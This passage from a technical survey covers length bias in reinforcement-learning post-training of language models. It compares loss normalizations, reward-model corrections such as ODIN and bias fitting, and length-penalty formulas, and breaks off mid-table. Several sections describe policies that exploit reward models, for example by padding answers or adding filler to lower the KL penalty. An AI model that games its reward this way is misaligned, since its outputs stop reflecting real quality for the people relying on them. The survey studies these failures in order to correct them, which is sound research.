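| Polaris | Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

GRPO's original averaging had higher accuracy than token averaging at the end of training in three of the four settings, but token averaging had higher peak accuracy in three of the four. Most of these gaps are a point or two, so neither rule is a safe default. Huang and colleagues find that token averaging does better when response lengths vary widely and worse when correct and wrong responses differ a lot in average length.

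*Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical reasoning model, notes that its token-level normalization covers only the local batch, the rollouts that one device processes together. Results therefore vary slightly with the local batch size, even when the overall batch size is constant.

Practitioners give contradictory advice on this. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) offers a sensible rule of thumb: suspect the loss averaging when length gradually rises while accuracy stays flat. But Verma then recommends averaging within each response first, which is the division that Dr. GRPO removes. Verma is right that long responses dominate a token average, but wrong that token averaging also reduces the penalty per token on long wrong answers. That reduction comes from dividing by each response's own length.

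### PPO and the reach of credit

PPO usually spreads credit with a method called generalized advantage estimation, whose parameter $\lambda$ sets how far back from the end of the response the final reward reaches. At each token the method computes a surprise $\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, the reward at that token plus the change in predicted value, where $s_t$ is the text so far. The advantage is a discounted sum of the surprises from there on:

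$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Suppose the only reward $r$ comes at the last of $T$ tokens and the value predictions barely change along the way. The last token then has an advantage of $R=r-V(s_{T-1})$, and a token $k$ places earlier has about $\lambda^k R$. Averaged over the response, this comes to

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\lambda^kR\;\approx\;\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}\qquad(\lambda<1,\ T\text{ large})$$

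At the common setting of $\lambda=0.95$, the average is $0.2R$ over 100 tokens and $0.02R$ over 1,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors short responses when the reward is positive and long ones when it is negative.

Their argument is again based on the value of the loss, but here the gradient supports the same conclusion. At $\lambda=0.95$, the last token of a failed response receives the full penalty, and a token 60 places earlier receives less than 5% of it. The update therefore strongly discourages stopping but barely affects most of the earlier decisions to continue. At $\lambda=1$, every decision receives the same penalty and the effects on length cancel on average, provided the code does not also divide by response length.

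The effect also depends on how much the value function has learned. If it already predicts failure accurately, $R$ is close to zero and the effect is small. The theorem assumes that $R$ has the same sign as the reward.

To test the idea, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on four olympiad problems it never solved, so every rollout earned a reward of −0.5. As the responses grew longer, the loss fell. They call this direct evidence that minimizing the loss causes the growth, but the formula makes the loss fall whenever responses get longer, whatever the cause.

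Their experiments on solvable problems are more persuasive. Under both PPO and GRPO, responses got shorter as accuracy rose on three sets of AIME competition problems, which the model initially solved 16% to 38% of the time. They then trained on eight problems from the MATH dataset, using PPO with no length term in the reward. On the MATH-500 test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 3,718 tokens to 2,041 and from 92.9% to 90.3%. They describe accuracy as stable, but it fell by one to three points on all three mathematics benchmarks for both models, though it rose on science questions.

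Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the discount but makes training noisier. In Fatemi and colleagues' analysis, if the value predictions can shift by up to $\varepsilon$ per token, the error over a response of $T$ tokens is on the order of $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$ for $\lambda<1$ and $\varepsilon T/2$ for $\lambda=1$. For a 10,000-token response, that is $20\varepsilon$ at $\lambda=0.95$ and $5{,}000\varepsilon$ at $\lambda=1$. They therefore advise keeping $\lambda$ below 1 and controlling length through the choice of problems, training first on hard ones and then on ones the policy solves at least occasionally. An intermediate value such as 0.99 is also possible. Credit reaches back roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, so raising $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 0.99 extends that reach from about 20 tokens to 100.

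### Penalties summed over tokens

A penalty that adds up over tokens is larger for longer responses, even if its purpose has nothing to do with length. The KL penalty is the main example. The log-ratio between policy and reference model for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so a response that drifts from the reference model by the same amount at every token receives a penalty proportional to its length.

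Suppose the average drift is 0.05 per token and the coefficient $\beta$ is 0.04. The penalty is then 0.2 for a 100-token response and 2.0 for a 1,000-token response. If the verifiable reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct 1,000-token derivation scores −1.0, which is lower than the −0.2 for a wrong 100-token answer.

The simplest fix is to base the KL penalty on the per-token average instead of the sum, which gives both responses a penalty of 0.002. That restrains the policy much less unless the trainer raises $\beta$. It also creates a new exploit, because a policy can lower its average by adding predictable filler on which it agrees with the reference model. Averaging also loses the sum's meaning as the correct KL divergence between distributions over whole responses. A trainer could also offset the penalty with a length bonus, at the risk of further exploits.

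There is little direct evidence for the effect. Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four olympiad problems that their model could not solve. All rollouts in a group failed, so the advantages were zero and only the KL term remained. The model's outputs soon shrank to under 80 tokens, and they suspect this happened because shorter responses have a smaller KL penalty. But the original GRPO formula already averages the KL term over each response's tokens, so a short response does not automatically have a smaller penalty. Also, a policy that starts out identical to the reference model has zero KL penalty at any length, so something else must have started the drift.

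Singhal and colleagues' runs with a length-only reward offer some indirect support, since outputs on two of the three datasets were longer without the KL penalty. But the penalty also discourages any change in typical length, so these runs do not isolate the effect of the sum.

### Whether longer reasoning means better reasoning

When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with verifiable rewards, responses got steadily longer as accuracy improved. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's length bias may explain part of this growth, which many researchers took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and correct itself. They also found self-reflection, with phrases such as "Aha" and "wait", in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

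Fatemi and colleagues go further and attribute the growth mainly to how the algorithm computes the loss. They point out that correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones. On MATH-500, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens when correct and 11,519 when wrong, and Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 529 and 1,107. These averages pool all questions, so difficult questions can account for much of the gap, a weakness shared by the pooled correlations between score and length.

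Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, explain the growth in length differently. They attribute it to the reward model's bias toward verbosity under learned rewards, and to inefficient reasoning under verifiable rewards, where the policy writes far more for a slightly higher chance of a correct answer. After 800 steps of ordinary GRPO, their model scored 41.0 on AIME 2024 with an average of 12,885 tokens. With a reward that discounted long responses, it scored 44.0 with an average of 8,760.

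These explanations are compatible. Fatemi and colleagues accept that a policy pushed to write more will sometimes reach a correct answer by continuing, and that training then reinforces the whole response. But the shorter outputs in their runs and those of Li and colleagues show that much of the length was unnecessary. A rising token count is therefore poor evidence of better reasoning unless accuracy falls when the trainer removes the extra tokens.

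### Opposite drifts in audio reasoning

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, saw outputs both grow and shrink uncontrollably with the same algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to reason about sound clips and answer multiple-choice questions, using GRPO with eight rollouts per question for 400 steps.

The first run used a verifiable reward, 90% for the correct answer and 10% for the required format. After a brief plateau, response length fell to nearly zero. In the second run, another model also graded the reasoning against a rubric, with no penalty for length. Responses grew longer and more erratic, then their length rose sharply to the limit of 1,024 tokens. The third run added a small length penalty to the rubric reward, and length stayed within a narrow band.

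| Reward | Length during training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 65.2% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Verifiable only | Fell to nearly zero | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| With rubric, no length penalty | Grew without settling | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| With rubric and length penalty | Stable | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

The last three columns give accuracy on audio benchmarks. The policy that had almost stopped reasoning still beat the original model by ten points on MMAU, so many of these questions evidently need little written reasoning. Yu and colleagues think the policy learned to earn the reward with terse answers and no reasoning. GRPO's division by length may have contributed, since it favors the shortest correct response. The KL penalty may have contributed too, though its coefficient was only 0.001. The experiment does not separate these causes.

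The growth in the second run has a clearer cause. Only the reward differed from the first run, and longer reasoning can satisfy more rubric items, as in the medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. The rubric reward outweighed any tendency of the algorithm to shorten outputs.

### From symptom to likely cause

The easiest first step is to log the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately for each prompt, because several of these effects lengthen one kind and shorten the other. Each test below requires only a short training run or reading the code.

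| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers lengthen while correct ones do not | Division by response length | Switch to a constant normalizer and change nothing else |
| Outputs grow under PPO while most rewards are negative | $\lambda$ below 1 | Raise $\lambda$, or add problems the policy sometimes solves |
| Outputs shrink when most groups are all correct or all wrong | KL penalty summed over tokens | Check whether the code sums or averages, then set $\beta$ to zero |
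| Training becomes unstable after a switch to token averaging | Long failures outweigh successes | Compare the total weight of each side, then try balanced averaging |
| Outputs shrink but accuracy keeps rising | The task needs little written reasoning | Compare accuracy with and without reasoning on held-out questions |
| Length and a learned or rubric score rise together | The reward itself favors length | Measure the correlation of score and length within prompts |

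## Training a reward model that does not pay for length

If a reward model's scores correlate with length among responses to the same prompt, a trainer can repair the model before reinforcement learning starts. The easiest repairs change the comparisons the model learns from, and the more laborious ones change its architecture or loss.

A repaired reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still produce a bad policy. Some studies nevertheless skip reinforcement learning and use a lighter test, either best-of-N sampling or direct preference optimization (DPO). Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, which the reward model has labeled in these studies. In both tests, the reward model scores text from a fixed source, so the policy has little chance to find text that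 the reward model overrates.

### Changing the comparisons

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the training data. Balancing groups the response pairs by difference in length, into bins 10 tokens wide, and discards pairs until the longer response wins as often as the shorter one in every bin. If 300 pairs have a winner about 20 tokens longer than the loser and 200 have a winner about 20 tokens shorter, balancing drops 100 of the first kind. Truncation uses a first reward model to score the pairs, discards roughly the half with the widest gaps in score, which mostly follow length, and trains a second model on the rest. Random pairing adds pairs in which the losing answer to one question is labeled better than the winning answer to a different question.

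| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy | Correlation | Stack: accuracy | Correlation | RLCD: accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Truncated | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |
| Random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the within-prompt correlation between score and length, but the resulting reward model was barely more accurate than chance. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because the longer response is preferred more often in the test pairs, as in the training pairs, and a model that ignores length can't use that pattern. But always picking the longer response would have been only 55.7% accurate, so the balanced model had learned very little about anything besides length.

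Random pairing was the only change that lowered the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. Singhal and colleagues did not design it with length in mind. A likely reason it works is that winning answers are slightly longer on average than losing ones, so the longer answer tends to lose in the added pairs.

The correlation between reward and length only loosely predicted the output length of policies trained on these reward models with PPO. On Stack, the balanced reward model led to answers of 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the original reward model and 203 before training, and a panel of model judges preferred them to the original policy's answers 57% of the time. Random pairing had a similar win rate on Stack (58%) but left the length at 256 tokens. On WebGPT, it cut the length from 230 to 139 tokens with almost no loss in win rate (49%). On RLCD, the outputs grew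 from 94 to 112 tokens, even though the correlation had fallen by a third, and the win rate was 44%. There is no result for a policy trained on the balanced WebGPT model.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took random pairing much further. For each prompt, they combined its two responses with the two responses to each of two other randomly chosen prompts. These six responses form 15 pairs, one of which is the original comparison. Eight pairs include one response to the prompt, which is labeled the winner. The other six include no response to the prompt and are labeled ties.

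The idea is that in ordinary preference data both responses are on topic, so a reward model can do well by comparing surface features, such as length and formatting, and ignoring the prompt. In the added pairs, a long or heavily formatted response loses if only it answers the wrong question, and ties with a plain response if both do. The method doesn't require anyone to specify which surface features the model wrongly rewards, so it may also correct for some that nobody has noticed.

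Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they claim to prove that training on the enlarged data removes the effect of any feature that does not depend on the prompt. The original comparisons are still in the data, and the preferred response is longer in about 60% of them, so a reward model could learn to check relevance first and then prefer the longer of two relevant responses.

Filtering the added pairs probably helps in practice. From a random half of them, the filter kept those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which selects for cases where that model's shortcuts fail. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, and in the larger set the preferred responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

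The repaired model's accuracy on the first version of RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gains came from difficult chat prompts (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suspect that such surface features matter less in mathematics and coding, where a trainer could use a verifiable reward anyway.

The tests covered best-of-N sampling and DPO, but not reinforcement learning. After DPO, the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, while the uncorrected win rate rose from 41.1% to 43.3%. Most of the improvement appears only with the benchmark's correction for length, but the uncorrected gain is still notable because shorter answers usually score lower on that measure.

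### ODIN's two scores

Data repairs leave the reward model free to find length again. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, instead give the model a separate place to put what it learns about length, and then remove that part. In an ordinary reward model, a single linear layer, or head, produces the score. ODIN has two heads that read the same internal features of the language model and give a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. During training their sum has to predict which response the rater chose:

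$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(r^Q(x,y_c)+r^L(x,y_c)-r^Q(x,y_r)-r^L(x,y_r)\Bigr)$$

Nothing in this loss determines which head learns what. A second loss does that, using the correlation of each score with the number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}}=\bigl|\operatorname{corr}(r^Q,|y|)\bigr|-\operatorname{corr}(r^L,|y|)$$

This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The length head can then account for any part of the raters' choices that correlates with length, and the quality head accounts for the rest. A third loss pushes the weights of the two heads to be orthogonal, so that the heads use different directions in the feature space. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would trivially satisfy both extra losses, so the trainer normalizes the weights to prevent this.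 Before reinforcement learning, the trainer discards the length head and uses only $r^Q$ as the reward.

Chen and colleagues trained ODIN from Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Kendall's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01 on test data, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

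The results are less impressive when split by length. When raters preferred the longer response, the ordinary reward model was 86.8% accurate and ODIN 82.4%. When they preferred the shorter one, the ordinary model was 39.3% accurate and ODIN 45.4%, both below chance. Since raters preferred the longer response in 66% of test pairs, these figures imply that the ordinary model picked the longer response about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%. ODIN therefore chose the longer response more often than the raters did, even though its score was nearly uncorrelated with length.

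This is probably because ODIN's loss controls the wrong correlation. It computes the correlation over the preferred responses in a batch, and separately over the rejected ones, so it mostly compares responses to different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues found with another correction that removing a pooled correlation can leave a correlation within individual prompts.

### ODIN against a plain length penalty

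ODIN improved the policies. Chen and colleagues trained them with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that uses the score of the policy's most likely response as its baseline. They then had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers to 300 open-ended prompts with the original model's answers. They used the frontier method described earlier to compare the results, plotting GPT-4's score against average length.

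The simpler alternative keeps the ordinary reward model and subtracts a constant $\alpha$ from the reward for every token. This raised the frontier under both algorithms, but ODIN raised it more. At average lengths of 210 tokens and above (the original model averaged 220), ODIN's frontier was also higher than that of an ordinary reward model with length penalties, limits on the reward, and a larger tuning budget.

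Two differences favor ODIN. One is that a constant penalty has to be tuned to a moving target. To remove the linear trend from the scores, $\alpha$ has to be

$$\alpha=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,|y|)}{\operatorname{Var}(|y|)}$$

and both quantities change as the policy's outputs change. The other is that a penalty can only shift scores by an amount proportional to length, whereas ODIN changes what the reward model learns from the text. For the comparison with the penalty, the researchers matched the other training settings, although limited computing power meant that they ran fewer experiments with the penalty.

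They also asked eight college students to compare answers to 60 prompts from policies matched for average length, at about 220, 238 or 265 tokens. The students preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths, and the margin grew with length. This is better evidence than the GPT-4 scores because length is unlikely to explain the result, but the study is small. In one published example, the prompt is to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. ODIN's policy corrects the sum in 18 tokens. The policy with a length penalty uses 69 tokens to make the same correction, add that this is a basic fact and offer further help.

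Later comparisons are less favorable to ODIN. In Liu and colleagues' DPO test, it produced the shortest answers, at 1,559 characters. Its length-controlled win rate was 48.3%, compared with 33.5% for the ordinary reward model, but its uncorrected win rate was 37.1%, below the ordinary model's 41.1%.

### A weak model that absorbs the shortcuts

ODIN requires the length of each response. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement with a product of experts, which multiplies the outputs of several models or, equivalently, adds their logarithms. A main reward model with 7 billion parameters and a smaller one with 560 million learn together to predict the raters' choices. The small model has a higher learning rate, and random noise in its inputs obscures the meaning of the words, so it can learn little besides crude patterns such as length. Once the small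 model accounts for those patterns, the main model gains less by learning them. The trainer discards the small model before PPO, much as ODIN discards its length head.

One experiment suggests that the small model learned about length. A policy trained on the small model alone wrote answers almost as long as those from a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. A separate reward model scored the answers from the policy trained on the small model below the original policy's.

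Shen and colleagues say that their method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for reward models based on BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca. With Alpaca and PPO, the average output length on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data grew by 14%, compared with 34% under an ordinary reward model. Human judges preferred the policy trained with their reward model to the ordinary one 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 did so 59.6% of the time. Shen and colleagues note that they had few samples for the human evaluation.

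The method also assumes that whatever a weak model can learn is a bias, but some simple patterns are good reasons to prefer a response. For example, if the weak model learns to detect responses in the wrong language, the main model gets less training signal to detect them, and the trainer then discards what the weak model learned.

### Fitting the shape of the bias

A penalty per token and a correlation both assume that the bias is linear in length, but Zhao and colleagues found that it rises steeply up to about 100 tokens and then stays nearly flat. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and not at all after that, and the trainer subtracts 0.004 per token. Lengthening an answer from 20 to 100 tokens still raises its score by 0.48 points, while lengthening it from 100 to 400 lowers its score by 1.2. The penalty leaves most of the bias in short answers and creates a bias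 against long ones, so it pushes the policy toward 100 tokens whatever the question.

Their method, bias fitting, has three stages. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire its usual bias. A small network then learns to predict the reward model's score from the number of tokens alone. Because it is free to learn a curve, its prediction $\hat r(|y|)$ can follow the steep part and the flat part. In the last stage, the reward model trains on the raters' choices plus a penalty on its correlation with that prediction:

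$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}+\bigl|\operatorname{corr}(r,\hat r(|y|))\bigr|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The shape of the reward model's remaining bias changes as the model changes, so training alternates between the two networks, with eight steps for each.

The table gives accuracy on the test pairs of Anthropic's dialogue data, split by whether raters preferred the longer or the shorter response. The "Picks longer" columns follow from those accuracies and the share of pairs in which raters preferred the longer response (58%).

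| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: longer preferred | Shorter preferred | Picks longer | Gemma2-9B: longer preferred | Shorter preferred | Picks longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 66% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

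Bias fitting reduced the reward model's preference for longer responses to about the same level as the raters', while overall accuracy stayed within a point of the ordinary model's. A length penalty and ODIN reduced this preference much less.

Zhao and colleagues avoided PPO because it takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to settings, so the policy results again come from best-of-N sampling and DPO. With DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, the length-controlled win rate against the starting model was 58.6% for the ordinary reward model, 57.7% with a length penalty, 58.9% for ODIN and 62.2% for bias fitting. Average output fell from 254 tokens with the ordinary model to 174 with bias fitting. On Gemma2-9B, bias fitting raised the win rate less, from 57.4% to 59.5%. With best-of-eight sampling, its gain was about four points on both models. These results don't show whether bias fitting would keep working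 over hundreds of updates, during which a policy may reach lengths and styles that the fitted curve never covered.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, also avoid assuming a linear relationship between length and score, but without fitting a curve. They sort responses into bins by length and penalize any difference between the bins' score distributions. They measure this difference with maximum mean discrepancy, which, with a suitable kernel, is zero only if the scores in every bin have the same average, spread and shape. One variant applies the penalty to all responses together, and another applies it separately to preferred and rejected ones.

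Wang and colleagues call the result a causal reward model because they want a score that would not change if the response were longer or shorter but otherwise equivalent. They acknowledge that independence from length is necessary for such a score but not sufficient. A score could favor padding on some prompts and brevity on others and still have the same distribution in every length bin.

Unlike bias fitting, this method has been tested with PPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both variants reached higher win rates at a given length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Wang and colleagues show this only in plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. When they ranked 50 responses to each prompt, stronger penalties moved shorter responses toward the top.

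### What else disappears with the correlation

ODIN, bias fitting and the causal reward model remove a feature that someone has named in advance. Wang and colleagues also applied their penalty to flattery and other biases, but they had to define and label each one first. A named feature is easy to measure, but a reward model usually has other biases that nobody has listed. Random pairing and the product of experts don't need a list because they use general rules. Random pairing treats anything that does not depend on the prompt as a bias, and the product of experts does the same for anything a weak model can learn. Either rule can be wrong in particular cases.

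Removing all correlation with length also removes whatever legitimate information length carries, and the size of this loss has a simple bound. If true quality has a correlation of $c$ with length, then a score with no correlation with length can have a correlation of at most

$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

with true quality. For $c=0.3$ the limit is 0.95, so the loss is negligible. For $c=0.6$ it is 0.80. Complete removal is therefore a reasonable default where length matters little and a poor one for tasks such as detailed explanation. The bound concerns the best possible score, and a real reward model may lose more.

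Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right amount of length depends on the question. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old invites a fuller answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy has a short one. Their reward model starts with two heads like ODIN's but keeps the length head. A third head reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

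$$r(x,y)=r^Q(x,y)+w(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

They trained four reward models on WebGPT, all starting from Vicuna-7B: this adaptive model, an ordinary one, one trained on balanced data, and ODIN. They then used each reward model to train a policy with PPO, and GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when raters preferred the longer | Errors when raters preferred the shorter | Policy: average length | Wins | Losses |
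|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% | 28% |

Balancing and ODIN both overcorrected. Their reward models made more errors when raters preferred the longer response than when they preferred the shorter one, the reverse of the ordinary reward model. The policy trained on balanced data wrote 125 tokens on average, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning, and lost to the ordinary policy far more often than it won. ODIN's loss is much less clear, because the margin was three points, its answers were a fifth shorter, and the comparison did not correct for GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers. The adaptive policy beat the ordinary policy with answers 13% shorter, so length bias in the judge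 would not explain its advantage.

It is unclear how well the adaptive model recognizes prompts that call for length. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if raters preferred the longer response, regardless of what the prompt asked for. A rater may have preferred the longer answer only because it was correct.

To test this more directly in a separate analysis, the researchers took comparisons from four advice forums, on academia, cooking, baking and law, and measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed when they lengthened one response and shortened the other. The adaptive model relied more on length in the forums where human ratings correlated more closely with length. ODIN relied on length little, and the ordinary model relied on it heavily in all four. These results illustrate the idea, but four forums are too few to establish it.

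The adaptive model's gain in accuracy over the ordinary reward model also depends on the dataset and the base model. It held on a set of Anthropic's dialogues (65.1% compared with 63.4%) but not on Stack (59.1% compared with 60.7%), and it disappeared on WebGPT when the reward models started from Llama 3 8B or Vicuna-13B. The adaptive model still beat balancing and ODIN in all of these settings, which supports the narrower claim that removing the influence of length altogether lowers accuracy.

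Putting the length score back into the reward also lets the policy exploit length again. The length head is trained to give higher scores to answers with more tokens, regardless of their content. On any prompt where $w(x)$ is large and positive, padding an answer therefore tends to raise its reward, just as it would with an ordinary reward model. The prompt can indicate that a long answer is welcome, but $w(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cannot distinguish useful detail from padding.

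## Penalizing long outputs

Adding a length penalty is easier than repairing a reward model, and the penalty works with either kind of reward because it requires only a token count. However, a badly designed penalty can make a short wrong answer score higher than a long correct one.

### Penalties on a learned reward

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO that left the reward model unchanged. The first is the penalty given earlier, $(1-|y|/N)\,s$, with $N$ set to about the average length of the original policy's answers, which was 100 tokens on WebGPT, 200 on Stack and 50 on RLCD. The second, omission, replaces any answer more than 24 tokens longer than $N$ with a random answer from the same batch. The third rescales the reward by its running mean and standard deviation, and the fourth triples the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12.

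The win rates below are against the policy trained with ordinary PPO, as judged by a panel of models. A dash marks a setting where training failed because the reward did not rise.

| Training | WebGPT: tokens | Win rate | Stack: tokens | Win rate | RLCD: tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 42% | 203 | 42% | 59 | 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 50% | 257 | 50% | 94 | 50% |
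| Length penalty | – | – | – | – | 72 | 44% |
| Omission of long answers | 127 | 48% | – | – | – | – |
| Rescaled reward | 128 | 49% | 249 | 46% | 82 | 41% |
| Tripled KL coefficient | 120 | 45% | 250 | 45% | 97 | 43% |

The penalty and omission each failed on two of the three datasets, and stricter versions generally made learning harder. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72 but lost about half of PPO's gain in win rate. Omission worked better on WebGPT, where it shortened answers by 45% without a statistically significant drop in win rate. The judges may favor longer answers, so the win rates could understate the quality of the shorter ones.

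The failures are less surprising given that only about 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT came from anything other than length. A penalty that cancels the reward for length leaves PPO with almost nothing else to improve, and it can't make the reward model measure quality any better.

### Formulas for checkable answers

With a verifiable reward, let $c(y)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest penalty, which *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) uses as a baseline, subtracts a fixed amount per token:

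$$R=c(y)-\lambda\,|y|$$

At $\lambda=0.00015$, a correct answer of 8,000 tokens scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is lower than the −0.075 for a wrong answer of 500 tokens. In general, a correct answer scores lower than a wrong one if it is more than $1/\lambda$ tokens longer, which is 6,667 tokens here. According to the paper, a large $\lambda$ may collapse the policy into short, incorrect outputs, while a small one may hardly shorten outputs at all.

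Under GRPO, lowering $\lambda$ does not fully solve the problem. If every rollout in a group is wrong, only the penalty distinguishes them, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $\lambda$:

$$A_i=-\frac{|y_i|-\operatorname{mean}(|y|)}{\operatorname{std}(|y|)}$$

Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, and seven use 8,000 tokens while the other uses 500. The short answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight would get without a length penalty. Its advantage would be the same if $\lambda$ were a hundred times smaller. The policy therefore learns to stop early on problems it cannot yet solve.

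Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, avoid this by charging only correct answers:

$$R=c(y)\Bigl(1-\alpha\,\sigma\Bigl(\frac{|y|-m}{d}\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $m$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An answer one standard deviation longer than average loses $0.73\alpha$, and one that is one standard deviation shorter loses $0.27\alpha$. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, even a very long correct answer gets a higher reward than any wrong one. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that an earlier method, Short-RL, became more stable by applying the length penalty only to correct answers, but that the reason was an open question. The behavior of groups in which every answer is wrong is probably part of the explanation.

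Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a discount instead of subtracting from it. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, uses

$$R=\frac{r(x,y)}{1+\alpha\,|y|/\bar\ell}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group. A wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, so with a reward of 0 or 1 this is also a penalty on correct answers only. Unlike a rule that depends on correctness, it also works with partial credit or a learned reward.

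Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a term that compares each answer with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$K=\frac12-\frac{|y|-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

The length term $K$ ranges from +0.5 for the shortest answer in the group to −0.5 for the longest. It is added to the reward of every correct answer, but to the reward of a wrong answer only when $K$ is negative, so a wrong answer can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

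Truncation ignores length up to a limit. In the hard version, an answer that passes the limit scores 0. DAPO uses a soft version, which starts charging at a distance $B$ before the limit $L$:

$$P(|y|)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le L-B\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L-B)-|y|}{B} & L-B<|y|\le L\\[2pt] -1 & |y|>L\end{cases}$$

Other designs make the penalty depend on difficulty, which they estimate from the share $a$ of rollouts that solve the problem. The adaptive length penalty (ALP), one of the methods in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, multiplies the charge per token by $a$, or by $1/G$ if that is larger, where $G$ is the group size:

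$$R=c(y)-\beta\,|y|\,\max\bigl(a,\,1/G\bigr)$$

*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to soft truncation. It multiplies the penalty $P$ by $a^\gamma$ for correct answers, with $\gamma=1$ in the paper's runs, and applies the full penalty to wrong answers.

The table applies each formula to an invented group of four answers, two of them correct. It sets $\lambda$ and $\beta$ to 0.00015, and $\alpha$ to 0.2 for Arora and Zanette and 0.33 for Li and colleagues. The hard limit is 4,000 tokens, and the soft limit is 10,000 with a buffer of 4,000.

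| Penalty | Correct, 8,000 tokens | Correct, 4,000 | Wrong, 500 | Wrong, 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge per token | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.08 | −0.90 |
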